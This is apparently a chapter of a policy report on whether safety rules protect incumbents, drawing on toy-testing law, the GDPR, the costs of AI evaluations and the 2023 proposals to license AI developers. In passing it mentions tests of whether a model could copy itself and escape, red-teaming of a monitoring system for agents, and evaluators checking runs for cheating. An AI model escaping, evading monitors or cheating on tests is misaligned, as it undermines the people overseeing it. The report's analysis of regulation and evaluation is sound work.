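In 2007 several dozen companies recalled children's products, many of them Chinese-made toys contaminated with lead, which can cause irreversible brain damage. Mattel, the largest American toymaker, issued six of the recalls, covering more than two million toys. In 2009 it agreed to pay a $2.3 million penalty for violating the ban on lead paint. Congress responded to the recalls with the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008. Robert Adler, a member of the commission that enforces the act, wrote in his *Supplemental Statement* (2011) that it was meant to make manufacturers check their products carefully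 before selling them.

The act requires a manufacturer or importer to certify that each children's product meets the federal safety rules, and to base the certificate on tests by a laboratory that the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) has recognised. The rules cover, for example, cribs, pacifiers, small parts that a child could swallow, and lead in paint and metal jewellery. By 2010 the commission had recognised nearly 250 independent laboratories.

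The act also lets a manufacturer use its own laboratory if it is "firewalled", or insulated from pressure by the rest of the company. The commission must find that the laboratory would protect consumers at least as well as an independent one. The laboratory must have procedures that let employees report pressure to the commission in confidence.

Mattel "pushed hard" for this provision while Congress was considering the bill, according to Claims Journal (2009), and seven of its laboratories were the first to qualify. Reason's *Plastic Politics* says Mattel spent $1 million lobbying for the provision, but *CPSC Exempts Mattel from Toy Testing Requirement*, which relays an Associated Press report, gives $1 million as the company's spending on all federal lobbying in 2007, so the amount spent on this provision is unclear. The timing favoured Mattel because, according to Reason, the approval came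 at the end of August 2009, just as a grace period ended and smaller toymakers had to start paying outside laboratories.

Any company with a laboratory could apply, and Apparel News' *CPSIA Testing in Focus, Exemptions for In-House Labs* reports that the commission did not approve all of Mattel's. In practice few companies could use this route. In 2010 the commission approved four more laboratories, two of them Mattel's, according to the list in In Compliance Magazine. Mattel then had nine of the eleven firewalled laboratories. The other two belonged to the packaging company MeadWestvaco and a Chinese printing firm, so no other big toymaker had one yet. In 2017 the commission's staff were still recommending a Mattel laboratory for accreditation.

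### What the tests cost small toymakers

The Associated Press put the price of outside testing at hundreds to thousands of dollars per product. This cost is fixed for each design, so the cost per toy depends on how many the company sells. A $1,000 test adds half a cent to each toy if the company sells 200,000 of them, and $5 if it sells 200. A craft business that makes many designs in small numbers therefore pays more per toy than its total sales would suggest.

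Small companies resented Mattel's exemption. Jill Chuckas, who owned a small business called Crafty Baby, told the San Mateo Daily Journal that it was going to the wrong company. A sarcastic post on the blog of Learning Resources (2010), a smaller toy company, asked readers to pity "little Mattel", which had just reported quarterly revenue of $880 million and could now test its toys for a fraction of what an independent laboratory would charge. As a competitor, Learning Resources had a stake in the matter. Don Mays of Consumers Union, a consumer advocacy group, objected on safety grounds, comparing in-house testing to a fox guarding a henhouse.

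Mattel replied that having its own laboratories let it do more testing than any other toy company, according to the Center for Environmental Health's *Third-Party Safety Tests Not Required by Mattel*. That is a plausible reason for wanting the provision, since without it Mattel would have had to pay outsiders to repeat its laboratories' work. By September 2009 Mattel had also gone two years without another lead recall, although that is a short record.

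Of the three industries, toys come closest to a case of a firm seeking a moat, but Mattel sought something narrower than the accusation implies. Congress was going to require testing whatever Mattel wanted, because frightened parents were demanding it. Mattel asked for a cheaper way to comply, which few other companies could use in practice. This fits Yandle's point that self-interested supporters care about the details of a rule. Lowering its own compliance costs can give a company the same advantage over competitors as raising theirs, and the company doesn't have to argue for a strict rule to do it. The lobbying record shows that Mattel wanted the provision, but not whether it valued the savings, the advantage over smaller toymakers or both.

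The effect on those toymakers is the least certain part of the case. There are many complaints and forecasts, such as the National Association of Manufacturers' warning that the law's lead limits would be "a practical impossibility" for thousands of businesses. A reliable count of toymakers that closed or withdrew products because of the tests is much harder to find, and would be difficult to interpret because the recession began around the same time.

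The commission first postponed some requirements, and Congress then amended the law in August 2011 to ease the burden on small-batch manufacturers, defined as those with no more than $1 million in yearly revenue from consumer products. These companies could skip outside testing under some of the rules for any product made in quantities of 7,500 or fewer. Their products still had to meet the safety standards and still needed outside tests under the rules for the most serious hazards, including those on lead paint, small parts, cribs and pacifiers.

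Later the commission decided that certain materials needed no testing and offered small firms an online guide called the Regulatory Robot. CPSC's *Regulatory Flexibility Act Review of Testing and Labeling Regulations* summarises comments in which businesses said that such measures had reduced their burden, though some still asked for more exemptions.

The $1 million threshold exempts the smallest sellers but not a toymaker with sales of $3 million, which is still too small to run its own accredited laboratory. Such a firm is also more likely than a home workshop to become a serious competitor. A small-firm exemption can therefore address the most sympathetic complaints about a rule while leaving most of its effect on competition in place.

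### Data protection and the suppliers of websites

The GDPR, which the EU adopted in 2016 and began to enforce on 25 May 2018, made it riskier and more expensive to handle personal data. Companies need a legal basis, such as consent, before using a person's data, and people can demand to see, correct or erase it. Small companies have no general exemption.

Most websites rely on outside vendors to sell advertising, load content and measure traffic, and many of these vendors collect data about visitors. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2020), in *Privacy & market concentration*, tracked which vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used before and after enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began. In the first week of enforcement, the sites' use of vendors for EU visitors fell by 15 percent. Sites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, so concentration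 in the vendor market (how far a few sellers dominate it) rose by 17 percent. Sites that faced larger potential penalties dropped more vendors.

A week is too short for compliance costs to have driven small vendors out of business, so the cause must lie mostly with their customers. A website can be liable for what its vendors do with visitors' data, and a large, familiar vendor may seem safer or may simply have a better product. In a 2020 presentation of the study, Johnson and colleagues listed this preference for large vendors as one way privacy rules can hurt competition, and large firms' greater resources for compliance as another. The preference can exist even if complying costs a small vendor nothing, so the theory of fixed costs doesn't account for it. A business could likewise prefer a large AI developer if a law made the business liable for using an unsafe model.

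Johnson and colleagues found that both changes had disappeared in the aggregate by the end of 2018, about seven months later. They lasted only among advertising vendors, the category that regulators examined most closely. One explanation is that websites removed vendors as a precaution and restored them when no fines followed, except where fines still seemed likely. If so, the effect on competition depended more on how strictly websites expected regulators to enforce the law than on its text.

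Greater concentration also doesn't prove that the large vendors gained. The increase came mainly from the rising relative shares of vendors owned by Google and Facebook. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), the published version of the study, reports the same pattern among vendors that use personal data. But a firm's share can rise while its business shrinks. Suppose a large vendor supplies 40 of every 100 services that websites use. If the total falls to 85 and the vendor keeps 38, its share rises from 40 to almost 45 percent even though it has lost customers. To gain, it would need to charge more or pick up the business that its smaller competitors had lost.

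### Apps that left and apps that never appeared

The effect on mobile apps looks far larger. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. They attributed the departure of about a third of the available apps to the GDPR, and found that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. In their model of how people choose apps and developers decide whether to launch them, the GDPR reduces both the use of apps and their benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run.

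The drop in new apps is better supported than the loss to consumers. Researchers observed the drop, but they estimated the loss by comparing two simulated markets, so it depends on their model being right. The estimate also leaves out the value of privacy, and *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, notes that apps did become less intrusive.

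Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) thought the estimate of departures was probably too high. They objected that the study lacked a key variable and a control condition, meaning a comparable set of apps that the GDPR did not affect. The study therefore could not rule out that other changes in the Play Store at around the same time had removed many of the apps. Their objection is reasonable, because an app store's owner can delete apps in bulk for reasons unrelated to the law. The lack of a control also weakens the finding on new apps, since the same store policies could have discouraged developers from submitting them. The drug studies could use Britain to see what would have happened anyway, but there is no equally good comparison for the GDPR's effect on apps.

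If the GDPR caused even part of the fall in new apps, that would support the prediction that fixed costs do more to keep out newcomers than to remove established firms. It would not show that incumbents gained a moat, because the study counts an abandoned flashlight app the same as a promising competitor to a Google product.

While the EU was drafting the GDPR, large American technology companies such as Google and Facebook lobbied mainly to soften it, so they had not sought any advantage it later gave them. But a company that has already paid to comply with a rule has less to gain from its repeal than a newcomer that has not, so it may later defend the rule even if it first opposed it.

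## What dangerous-capability evaluations cost and who can pay

The price of the tests is the first factor in whether an AI testing law would burden small firms as the drug and toy laws did. One run of an automated test can cost less than a dollar, while an eight-week laboratory trial with human volunteers cost $1.9 million. Running the full range of tests on one new model would cost a developer perhaps $3.5 million. That is a small fraction of the cost of training a leading model but most of a small start-up's yearly budget.

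### Automated tests

The cheapest tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks that a computer can mark. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the site of the model-hosting company Hugging Face, collects prices for many of them. In 2022, HELM, a broad set of written tests, cost between $85 and $10,926 in access fees per commercial model. Researchers later found that they could cut the computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank the models in nearly the same order. Safety tests may be harder to shorten, because the questions that best rank models are not necessarily those that would reveal a rare dangerous ability.

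Tests of agents, which are models that use software tools over many steps, cost more and are harder to shorten. The best method so far shortens them by a factor of 2 to 3.5. One pass through GAIA, a test of general assistance, can cost $2,829. PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 research papers, costs about $9,500. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a research project, spent about $40,000 running nine models on nine benchmarks, or roughly $4,400 per model. Most of these benchmarks measure general skill rather than danger, but a long hacking test uses computing time in much the same way.

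A single run is also weak evidence. On one benchmark, agents succeeded 60 percent of the time on a single run, but only 25 percent of the time when they had to succeed on all eight runs. Running everything eight times would raise the leaderboard's bill to about $320,000, or $36,000 per model, and PaperBench's to about $76,000 per agent.

Cheap tests can also make a model look safer than it is. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that tests with modest computing budgets understate what agents can do in cyberattacks and may now miss large gains. But spending more doesn't guarantee a better test. On a web-browsing benchmark described in Hugging Face's article, one combination of model and software cost $1,577 and succeeded 40 percent of the time, while another cost $171 and succeeded 42 percent of the time.

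People still do much of the work of evaluating a model. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure used by METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI models work on their own. METR runs each task six times, for about 1,000 runs per model. This takes at least one to two weeks, rather than the one day it would take in theory, because people have to repair the software and check for cheating.

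METR also pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks so that it can measure how hard they are. METR researcher David Rein explains in an AXRP interview, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), that longer tasks need more specialised people, who charge more and fail more often. When METR (2026) expanded its task set in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. By May it was warning that its results above 16 hours were unreliable. Evaluators therefore have to keep paying for harder tasks as models improve.

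### Red-teamers, reviewers and laboratory trials

Red-teamers are specialists who try to make a model give dangerous help. The Future Society, a nonprofit that wanted stricter rules for AI models, estimated the cost of their work in a 2023 memo, *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis*, using a San Francisco salary of €424,906 a year. Two red-teamers working for three months would cost about €212,000, and three operations and legal officers would bring the team's cost to €362,500. The nonprofit assumed that developers would hire this team in addition to the red-teamers they already had.

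The memo also estimated the cost of a month of outside review. Ten days of expert time at $3,000 a day come to about €28,000, and the reviewing organisation's other charges add €30,000. The developer also spends about €34,000 on its own staff to help the reviewers. These figures are guesses about a market that barely existed, based partly on the cost of approving cars, medical devices and construction products.

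Arranging secure access is part of the staff's work, and the memo doesn't price it separately. Before METR can test an unreleased model, it has to set up access controls and fix problems with an unfamiliar interface. To test an open-weight model, it needs a hosting company that runs the model correctly and keeps no copy of METR's private tasks.

The most expensive item with a known price is a trial of whether AI helps beginners do dangerous biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Half had internet access alone, and the other half also had the leading models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a biosafety laboratory, attempting steps that resemble building a virus from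 its genetic sequence. Only 5.2 percent of the AI group and 6.6 percent of the internet-only group completed the three core tasks.

METR (2026) puts the cost of the trial at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. The trial also took four people more than a year of dedicated work, but it was too small to settle the question because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A law that demanded firm evidence that a model gives no such help would require a larger and more expensive trial.

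Researchers can save money by leaving out laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a study of 57 novices who worked only on computers. That design can't show whether someone can keep cells alive or avoid contaminating a sample, and Hong and colleagues found that models' high scores on written biology tests had overstated how much the models helped in practice. Trials with teams of experts would be even harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success in original research is difficult to define.

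### Which costs come back with each model

These costs are fixed in that they hardly grow with sales, but many recur with every release. A new model needs new test runs, more red-teaming, another outside review and updated documents. A developer pays for other things only once, such as setting up a quality management system and training staff to use it.

Designing benchmarks is a recurring cost because each one becomes less useful as models improve. METR estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million to create and LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark, $2.9 million. Developers could once use such tests to show that a model knew less than an expert and so was unlikely to be dangerous. Models now beat experts on most of them, often within months, and a high score cannot rule out danger. Laboratory trials also become outdated quickly. Four new leading models came out while the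 2025 trial was running.

Sharing tools and trials can reduce these costs. AISI's researchers develop Inspect, a free platform for running tests, which METR uses. Governments can also do some testing at public expense, as AISI did when it tested leading models with large computing budgets. METR notes that most of the cost of a laboratory trial is fixed and that adding another model is straightforward. It suggests holding trials twice a year, either funded jointly by AI companies or run by government institutes. If five developers split the cost of a trial like the one in 2025, each would pay $380,000.

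A shared trial helps a challenger only if the organisers include its model and charge it a fair price. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, was one of two funders of the 2025 trial, which tested models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Published test data may be more useful to smaller developers. Hugging Face's article argues that a developer, a university, an auditor and a journalist may each pay for nearly the same test because nobody shares the detailed results.

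Another advantage of being somewhat behind the leading developers is that evaluations should cost less. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that a new ability soon becomes much cheaper to use once the leading models have it. Testing a later model for that ability should become cheaper too, and by then someone else may have built the test. The speaker still expected thorough and timely testing of new abilities to cost perhaps millions of dollars a year.

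### What the published estimates cover

The Future Society's memo is the most detailed published estimate for developers of general-purpose models. It priced a draft article of the European Union's AI Act that the European Parliament had proposed, not the final law. It chose that draft because it was the strictest version under negotiation, and counted only work that the rule would add to what developers already did. The totals below combine its figures for internal tests, outside review, documentation and quality management:

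| Training computation (operations) | Assumed investment in the model (€ million) | Cost of compliance (€ million) | Compliance as a share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 61 | 0.82 | 1.34 |
| 10^25 | 234 | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4, about 2.1 × 10^25 | 457 | 1.03 | 0.22 |
| 10^26 | 1,993 | 1.41 | 0.07 |

A hundredfold increase in computation raises compliance costs by only about 70 percent, so the smallest developer in the table pays about 19 times as large a share as the largest. The memo still calls the burden negligible for all the developers.

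That conclusion depends on generous assumptions about what developers spend. The memo counts the full purchase price of the chips, although a developer can reuse them for later models, on the grounds that the capital to buy them is the real obstacle. It also assumes that every developer spends €41 million a year on wages, half of what OpenAI spent on staff in 2022. At 10^24 operations, wages make up two-thirds of the investment. A challenger that spent only €5 million on wages would spend about 3.4 percent of its investment on compliance, not 1.34 percent. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of training a model with 10^25 operations at tens of millions of euros. If the true figure was €30 million, compliance would add about 3.3 percent to that cost.

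Opponents of regulation can cite much higher percentages. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that complying with the AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and models, or add 17 percent to development costs. If both figures describe the same project, its development budget is only about €2.4 million. For a model that costs €100 million to develop, 17 percent would be €17 million, more than 40 times the €400,000 estimate.

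*How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reports that Germany's Federal Statistical Office put the cost of a "high-risk" system at roughly $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year afterwards. The AI Act applies that label to AI used for sensitive purposes such as hiring, so the figure does not cover testing a general-purpose model. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models gives no figure and mentions only a "significant investment of time and resources".

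American estimates should be read with the same care. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reports an official estimate of more than $3 billion in first-year costs for changes to California's privacy rules. That total covers up to 52,326 ordinary businesses, and about $2 billion of it is for cybersecurity. The required risk assessment would take each business 120 hours and cost $6,768.

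Rinehart also examined a Commerce Department proposal under President Biden that would have required AI developers to report quarterly on advanced models and large computing clusters. The department expected the work to take 5,000 hours a year across no more than 15 companies, or about 333 hours each if there were 15. At the $100.61 an hour that California's economists assumed for lawyers, that is about $33,500 per company. Trade groups thought the department's estimate was far too low. The head of a cryptocurrency payments company, which was not an AI developer, suggested $570,000 to $815,500 a year.

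Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked several chatbots how long a leading developer would need to comply with New York's RAISE bill as it stood in June 2025. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. At the same lawyer's wage, the first year would cost between $108,000 and $283,000, excluding auditors' fees and computing. These figures deserve little weight because chatbots have no records of actual compliance to draw on, but even the highest cost is small for a company training a model that costs $100 million.

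### Four budgets

Testing one new model could cost roughly $930,000 for a basic programme or $3.5 million for a full one. The basic figure combines The Future Society's lowest total, about $890,000, with the cost of eight passes through nine agent benchmarks. The full figure starts from the memo's highest total, about $1.53 million. It adds $110,000 for the same benchmark runs and eight passes through PaperBench, and $1.9 million for a biology trial paid for by one developer.

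According to *Certified Safe*, the most capable models of 2024 cost more than $100 million to train, and if the trend at that time continued, the most expensive would cost $1 billion by 2027. The full programme would cost about 3.5 percent of $100 million, or 0.35 percent of $1 billion.

Training is only part of what a leading laboratory spends. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, estimate that competing with OpenAI, Google or Anthropic takes tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips, plus several billion a year just to answer users' requests. The table assumes that a leading laboratory spends $10 billion a year, and uses round numbers for the other budgets to illustrate the scale:

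| Developer | Assumed yearly budget | Basic programme ($0.93 million) | Full programme ($3.5 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory | $10 billion | 0.009% | 0.035% |
| Mid-sized developer | $200 million | 0.5% | 1.8% |
| Start-up that fine-tunes others' models | $5 million | 19% | 71% |
| University or volunteer group | $100,000 | 9 times the budget | 35 times the budget |

The mid-sized developer could pay, though with three major releases a year the full programme would cost more than 5 percent of its budget. The start-up could not keep paying for long. It adapts existing models by training them a little further, and might do so many times a year, so a rule that treated each adapted model as new would be ruinous. If it could rely on the original developer's tests, it might need to test only the effects of its own changes.

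The university group could not afford even the basic programme. Documentation requirements could also be a problem for it. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) argues that the AI Act's requirements would place a substantial burden of this kind on ordinary researchers whose work falls under them.

The cost gap between an incumbent and a challenger is probably wider than these percentages show, because incumbents already run many of these tests. Even so, the cost of testing alone is unlikely to drive out a company that can afford to train a leading model. To create a moat, a law would have to cover much smaller developers, impose a greater burden than the tests (such as a long delay), or require tests that models with released weights cannot pass.

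### The shortage of evaluators

Evaluations could be delayed because few organisations can do this work well. According to METR's account of the biology trial, the main barrier to running more such trials is finding skilled staff, especially people who can run a complex study, with money a lesser constraint. METR doesn't promise to test every important model. In May 2026, its list of recent models without a published result included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.3. If even well-known models can go without a result, a challenger may have trouble getting an evaluator's attention.

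Delaying a release could cost a developer more than the tests themselves. The mid-sized developer in the table spends about $15 million every four weeks, more than four times the price of the full programme. During a delay it could still sell its old model and work on the next one, so it would not lose that whole amount, but a new product might be its best chance of winning customers from the leaders.

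The Future Society's memo counts the fees and staff time for a review but not the sales lost during it. It assumes that a model trained with 10^26 operations needs a three-month outside review and has a 90 percent chance of having to repeat it, which implies an average of 5.7 months under review. Developers could shorten the wait by starting the review during training, if an evaluator was available.

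Incumbents would have a head start in finding an evaluator. METR has assessed how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic and has red-teamed the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. Through such work, evaluators learn a company's systems and its staff learn what evaluators need. METR has also measured models from DeepSeek and other challengers that publish their weights, so small developers are not shut out. It doesn't accept funding from leading laboratories, so incumbents cannot outbid everyone else for its time. But it tends to prioritize tests that help assess the risks of models acting on their own, and the models that raise the most concern are often the incumbents'.

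Those same relationships make evaluators look less independent. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), a September Axios report, describes a race to decide who will check AI systems while companies wait for Congress or the White House to act. Some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies.

METR was one of their targets. It had investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, and one of the lead outside investigators was married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said he joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee had also recently moved to METR. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field had always been small and that people from the leading labs were well suited to testing models.

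Excluding everyone with ties to an incumbent would make reviews more credible but worsen the shortage of reviewers. The contractor Booz Allen already evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many existing evaluations fail to measure how often models create software vulnerabilities or how much their answers vary. Booz Allen sells a competing service, but Hugging Face's figures on repeated runs support his complaint about variation.

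Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese laboratories review each other's models. That would avoid the shortage of skilled evaluators by using people who already have the skills, but a challenger might have to show an unreleased model to its strongest competitors.

Lawmakers can also delay mandatory audits until there are more evaluators. A 2025 draft of SB 53, a California AI safety bill, would have required yearly outside audits starting in 2030. A State Assembly analysis explains that the delay was meant to give the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. Legislators later dropped the audits. Such a delay spares challengers from waiting for auditors who might serve incumbents first, but it also removes the guaranteed demand that could persuade new auditors to enter the market.

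## The 2023 proposals to license AI developers

A developer that cannot find or afford an evaluator may still be able to release its model and risk a fine, but a licensing law would bar it from releasing the model at all. In May 2023 OpenAI and its largest investor, Microsoft, both asked the United States for such a law, and many of the best-known accusations of moat-building were responses to those requests.

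### What the companies asked for

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed three measures to a U.S. Senate subcommittee. According to the official record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, he wanted an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can revoke the licence. Models would have to pass specific tests before release, such as a test of whether they could copy themselves and escape onto other computers. Independent experts would audit the results. Altman said the licence should apply only to models much more powerful than those of the time.

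Altman gave no figure for the licensing threshold. He said the easiest measure would be the amount of computation used in training, which officials could raise or lower as algorithms improved, but he would have preferred to list capabilities, such as helping to create new biological agents. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) also records him promising a different framework for start-ups, individual researchers and open-source projects below the threshold. Asked about the dangers of a new agency, he described the moat himself, as a burden that "a company like us could handle, but a smaller one couldn't". Six days later, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) repeated that less capable models should escape "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". But Altman's written answers that June, *Questions for the Record* (2023), listed the protection of smaller firms among the "open questions",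 and nobody had yet drafted the exemption.

Microsoft's *Governing AI*, published on 25 May, endorsed Altman's call. Microsoft wanted developers of "highly capable" models to give notice of large training runs, assess the risks, and have their own staff and outsiders test each model before release. It proposed starting with a computation threshold and later replacing that with one based on capabilities.

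Microsoft also wanted licences for the data centres where developers test or run these models. Yandle's advice to watch the details applies here, because Microsoft is one of the world's largest operators of them. The idea has a safety rationale, since operators can guard models against theft and check that customers have licences. Microsoft added that developers could qualify to run their own centres. However, a challenger that did so would need two licences, whereas OpenAI, as Microsoft's customer, would need one.

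Other large companies were less keen. IBM's witness at the May hearing, Christina Montgomery, did not think a new agency was necessary and wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI. She accepted only that some tools might need a licence. In a policy paper that Microsoft quotes, Google recommended that existing regulators extend their oversight to AI. If large developers had generally seen licensing as a useful moat, Google in particular should have been more enthusiastic.

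### The academic case

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., July 2023) made the fullest argument for licensing. It argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a released model, and that models spread quickly. A fine imposed after the harm might therefore come too late. A regulator could instead require developers to get a licence before releasing a model widely, as with a new drug, or even before training it, because someone could steal the model before its release.

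The group was not independent of the industry. Eight of its 24 authors listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or the research arm of Cohere, a smaller developer. In written answers dated about two weeks before the paper came out, Altman defended licensing with the same four examples as the paper, in the same order: air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. But the paper notes that being listed as an author did not imply agreement with every claim.

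The proposal by Anderljung and colleagues is also more cautious than the companies' statements. It would require licences only for the most dangerous activities, and only where other regulation looked inadequate. They wrote that licensing the models of 2023 could impose excessive burdens. They also warned that licensing could concentrate power in the companies that held licences, and that regulation can strengthen incumbents even when regulators are well informed. Their remedies included subsidies for smaller developers, powers to stop abuses of market dominance, and waiting periods before officials could take jobs in the industry.

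Their example threshold was 10^26 operations, nearly five times the estimated computation used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. A developer working at that scale would be investing about €2 billion, by The Future Society's figures. The group saw this link between computation and ability to pay as an advantage of the threshold.

The protection might not have lasted, because the group suggested lowering the threshold over time as better algorithms let developers get the same capabilities from less computation. If the computation needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a threshold that kept pace would fall to 1.25 × 10^25 after three years, below the level of GPT-4. The rule would still cover equally capable models, but they would cost less to build, so smaller companies would come under it.

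Open-weight models raised a further difficulty because someone could download a model that was below the threshold and train it until it passed. The group considered minimum requirements for publishing such models as one answer. They also wanted developers to be able to withdraw a released model quickly, which nobody can do once the public has copies of the weights.

### Why a licence is the strongest barrier

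Most safety rules make it more expensive to enter a market, but a licensing rule makes entry illegal without official approval, so even a well-funded challenger can be refused.

In the earlier example of three developers, a testing rule that drove one firm out left the other two with $170 million each. If a regulator instead refused the third firm a licence and charged the others nothing, the two would keep $200 million each, because they would lose a competitor without having to pay for tests. No incumbent could count on a regulator doing this, but the example shows why economists since Stigler have treated control over entry as a valuable favour.

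A regulator can deter entry without refusing anyone. Suppose a challenger must spend $100 million on training before it can apply to release its model. If it expects an 80 percent chance of approval, a successful model has to earn $125 million for the project to break even on average. An incumbent that spends the same amount but expects a 95 percent chance needs only about $105 million. The gap comes entirely from uncertainty about the official's decision and would exist even if the application were free. Requiring a licence before training would remove this risk for the challenger, but could stop it from building the model at all.

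Licensing carries risks for incumbents too. At the hearing, Senator Lindsey Graham said that the power to put a company out of business would encourage it to behave, and Altman agreed that an agency should have that power. An incumbent may have more to fear from losing its licence than a start-up does, because it has a larger business to lose. Licensing therefore protects incumbents from competition only if officials are more willing to refuse newcomers than to punish established firms.

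### The accusations and the "no moat" memo

Twelve days before Altman testified, the newsletter SemiAnalysis published "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI", a leaked memo by a Google researcher. The researcher wrote that outside developers working with a leaked Meta model were making rapid improvements at very little cost, and predicted that people would not pay for a restricted model if a free one was about as good.

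The timing led critics of licensing to suspect that companies unable to keep their lead by technical means might ask the government to protect it. The memo is evidence that one Google employee saw the commercial threat, but it recommended learning from the open-source developers, not regulating them. Google was also less enthusiastic about a new agency than OpenAI was.

People who wanted regulation raised the concern about capture at the hearing itself. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who supported an agency and safety reviews, warned of rules so burdensome that "only the big players can do it". Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, said that rules could help "the big guys" get bigger and exclude competitors. Nine days later, Fortune (2023) reported that some people had the same fear about Microsoft's plan.

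Others rejected licensing outright. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, compared a licence to train models with a licence to write code and said that requiring one would further concentrate power. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen used Yandle's story to cast some AI executives as bootleggers who stood to profit from a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from start-ups and open-source competition.

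Andreessen's word "cartel" fits one of OpenAI's ideas better than it fits the licence. *Governance of superintelligence* suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit the yearly growth in AI capabilities, backed by a new organisation. OpenAI offered this as a safety measure, but competitors who agree to improve their products more slowly are also restricting competition, even if they exclude no one.

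In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". He predicted that if their warnings about AI succeeded, a few companies would control the technology. Andrew Ng, who had co-founded Google's AI research team, told the Australian Financial Review that some large companies were spreading fear of human extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI. He called mandatory licensing "massively, colossally dumb".

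All four critics had something to lose from licensing. Hugging Face hosts open-weight models, and Ng ran a fund that started AI companies. Meta could have afforded any licence, but it was publishing its model weights and benefited when outsiders improved them. Andreessen's firm invested in start-ups that licensing might have delayed, though it also owned shares in OpenAI, which would have gained if licensing did protect large developers from competition. Altman, who supported licensing, told the Senate that he held no equity in OpenAI. That removed the simplest personal motive, but the company and its investors still had a stake in the outcome.

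The critics overstated their case against the proposals as written. Altman and Microsoft both said they wanted to spare small and open-source developers, and a start-up adapting someone else's model would have used far fewer than 10^26 operations. The critics had a better argument about what Congress might do with the idea, which within four months had expanded beyond the limits set by Altman, its best-known supporter. In September 2023, Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley published a framework for a law that included licensing by an independent body. Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023) supported it. The senators gave GPT-4 as an example of a model that should be covered, although Altman had said that licensing was not for current models. They also included high-risk uses such as facial recognition, where many suppliers are far smaller than OpenAI.

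### What later studies made of licensing

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Guha, Lawrence and colleagues examined four popular proposals: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. They argue that a rule can be badly matched to the harm it is meant to prevent, and that a rule serving one goal can damage another. They also doubt that governments have the technical tools and staff to make such schemes work.

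A licensing agency can sensibly refuse a dangerous model only if it has tests that identify danger, and Anderljung and colleagues admitted that no robust and comprehensive set of tests existed. Without one, officials would have to rely on their own judgement of the developer, which tends to help companies they already know. Stricter licensing requirements might block more of the dangerous models, but they would also exclude more competitors.

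*Certified Safe* shows what a full approval system might involve. It follows the procedure that the Federal Aviation Administration uses for new types of aircraft:

1. Before training a model above a large computation threshold, the developer obtains permission, based on its security measures and its forecast of what the model will be able to do.
2. During training, the regulator sets the requirements for release and the developer plans an experiment to meet each one.
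3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator states the conditions under which the developer may release it.

The case for copying aviation is its safety record. American commercial flights, which number more than ten million a year, had only two deaths between 2010 and the publication of *Certified Safe* in 2024. But an entrant would have to wait for an official at several points in the process. The first companies to go through it would also help work out what counts as adequate evidence, and later applicants with different designs might have to follow their example. *Certified Safe* lists the burden of regulation among five major challenges and recommends research into reducing it before any government adopts the system.

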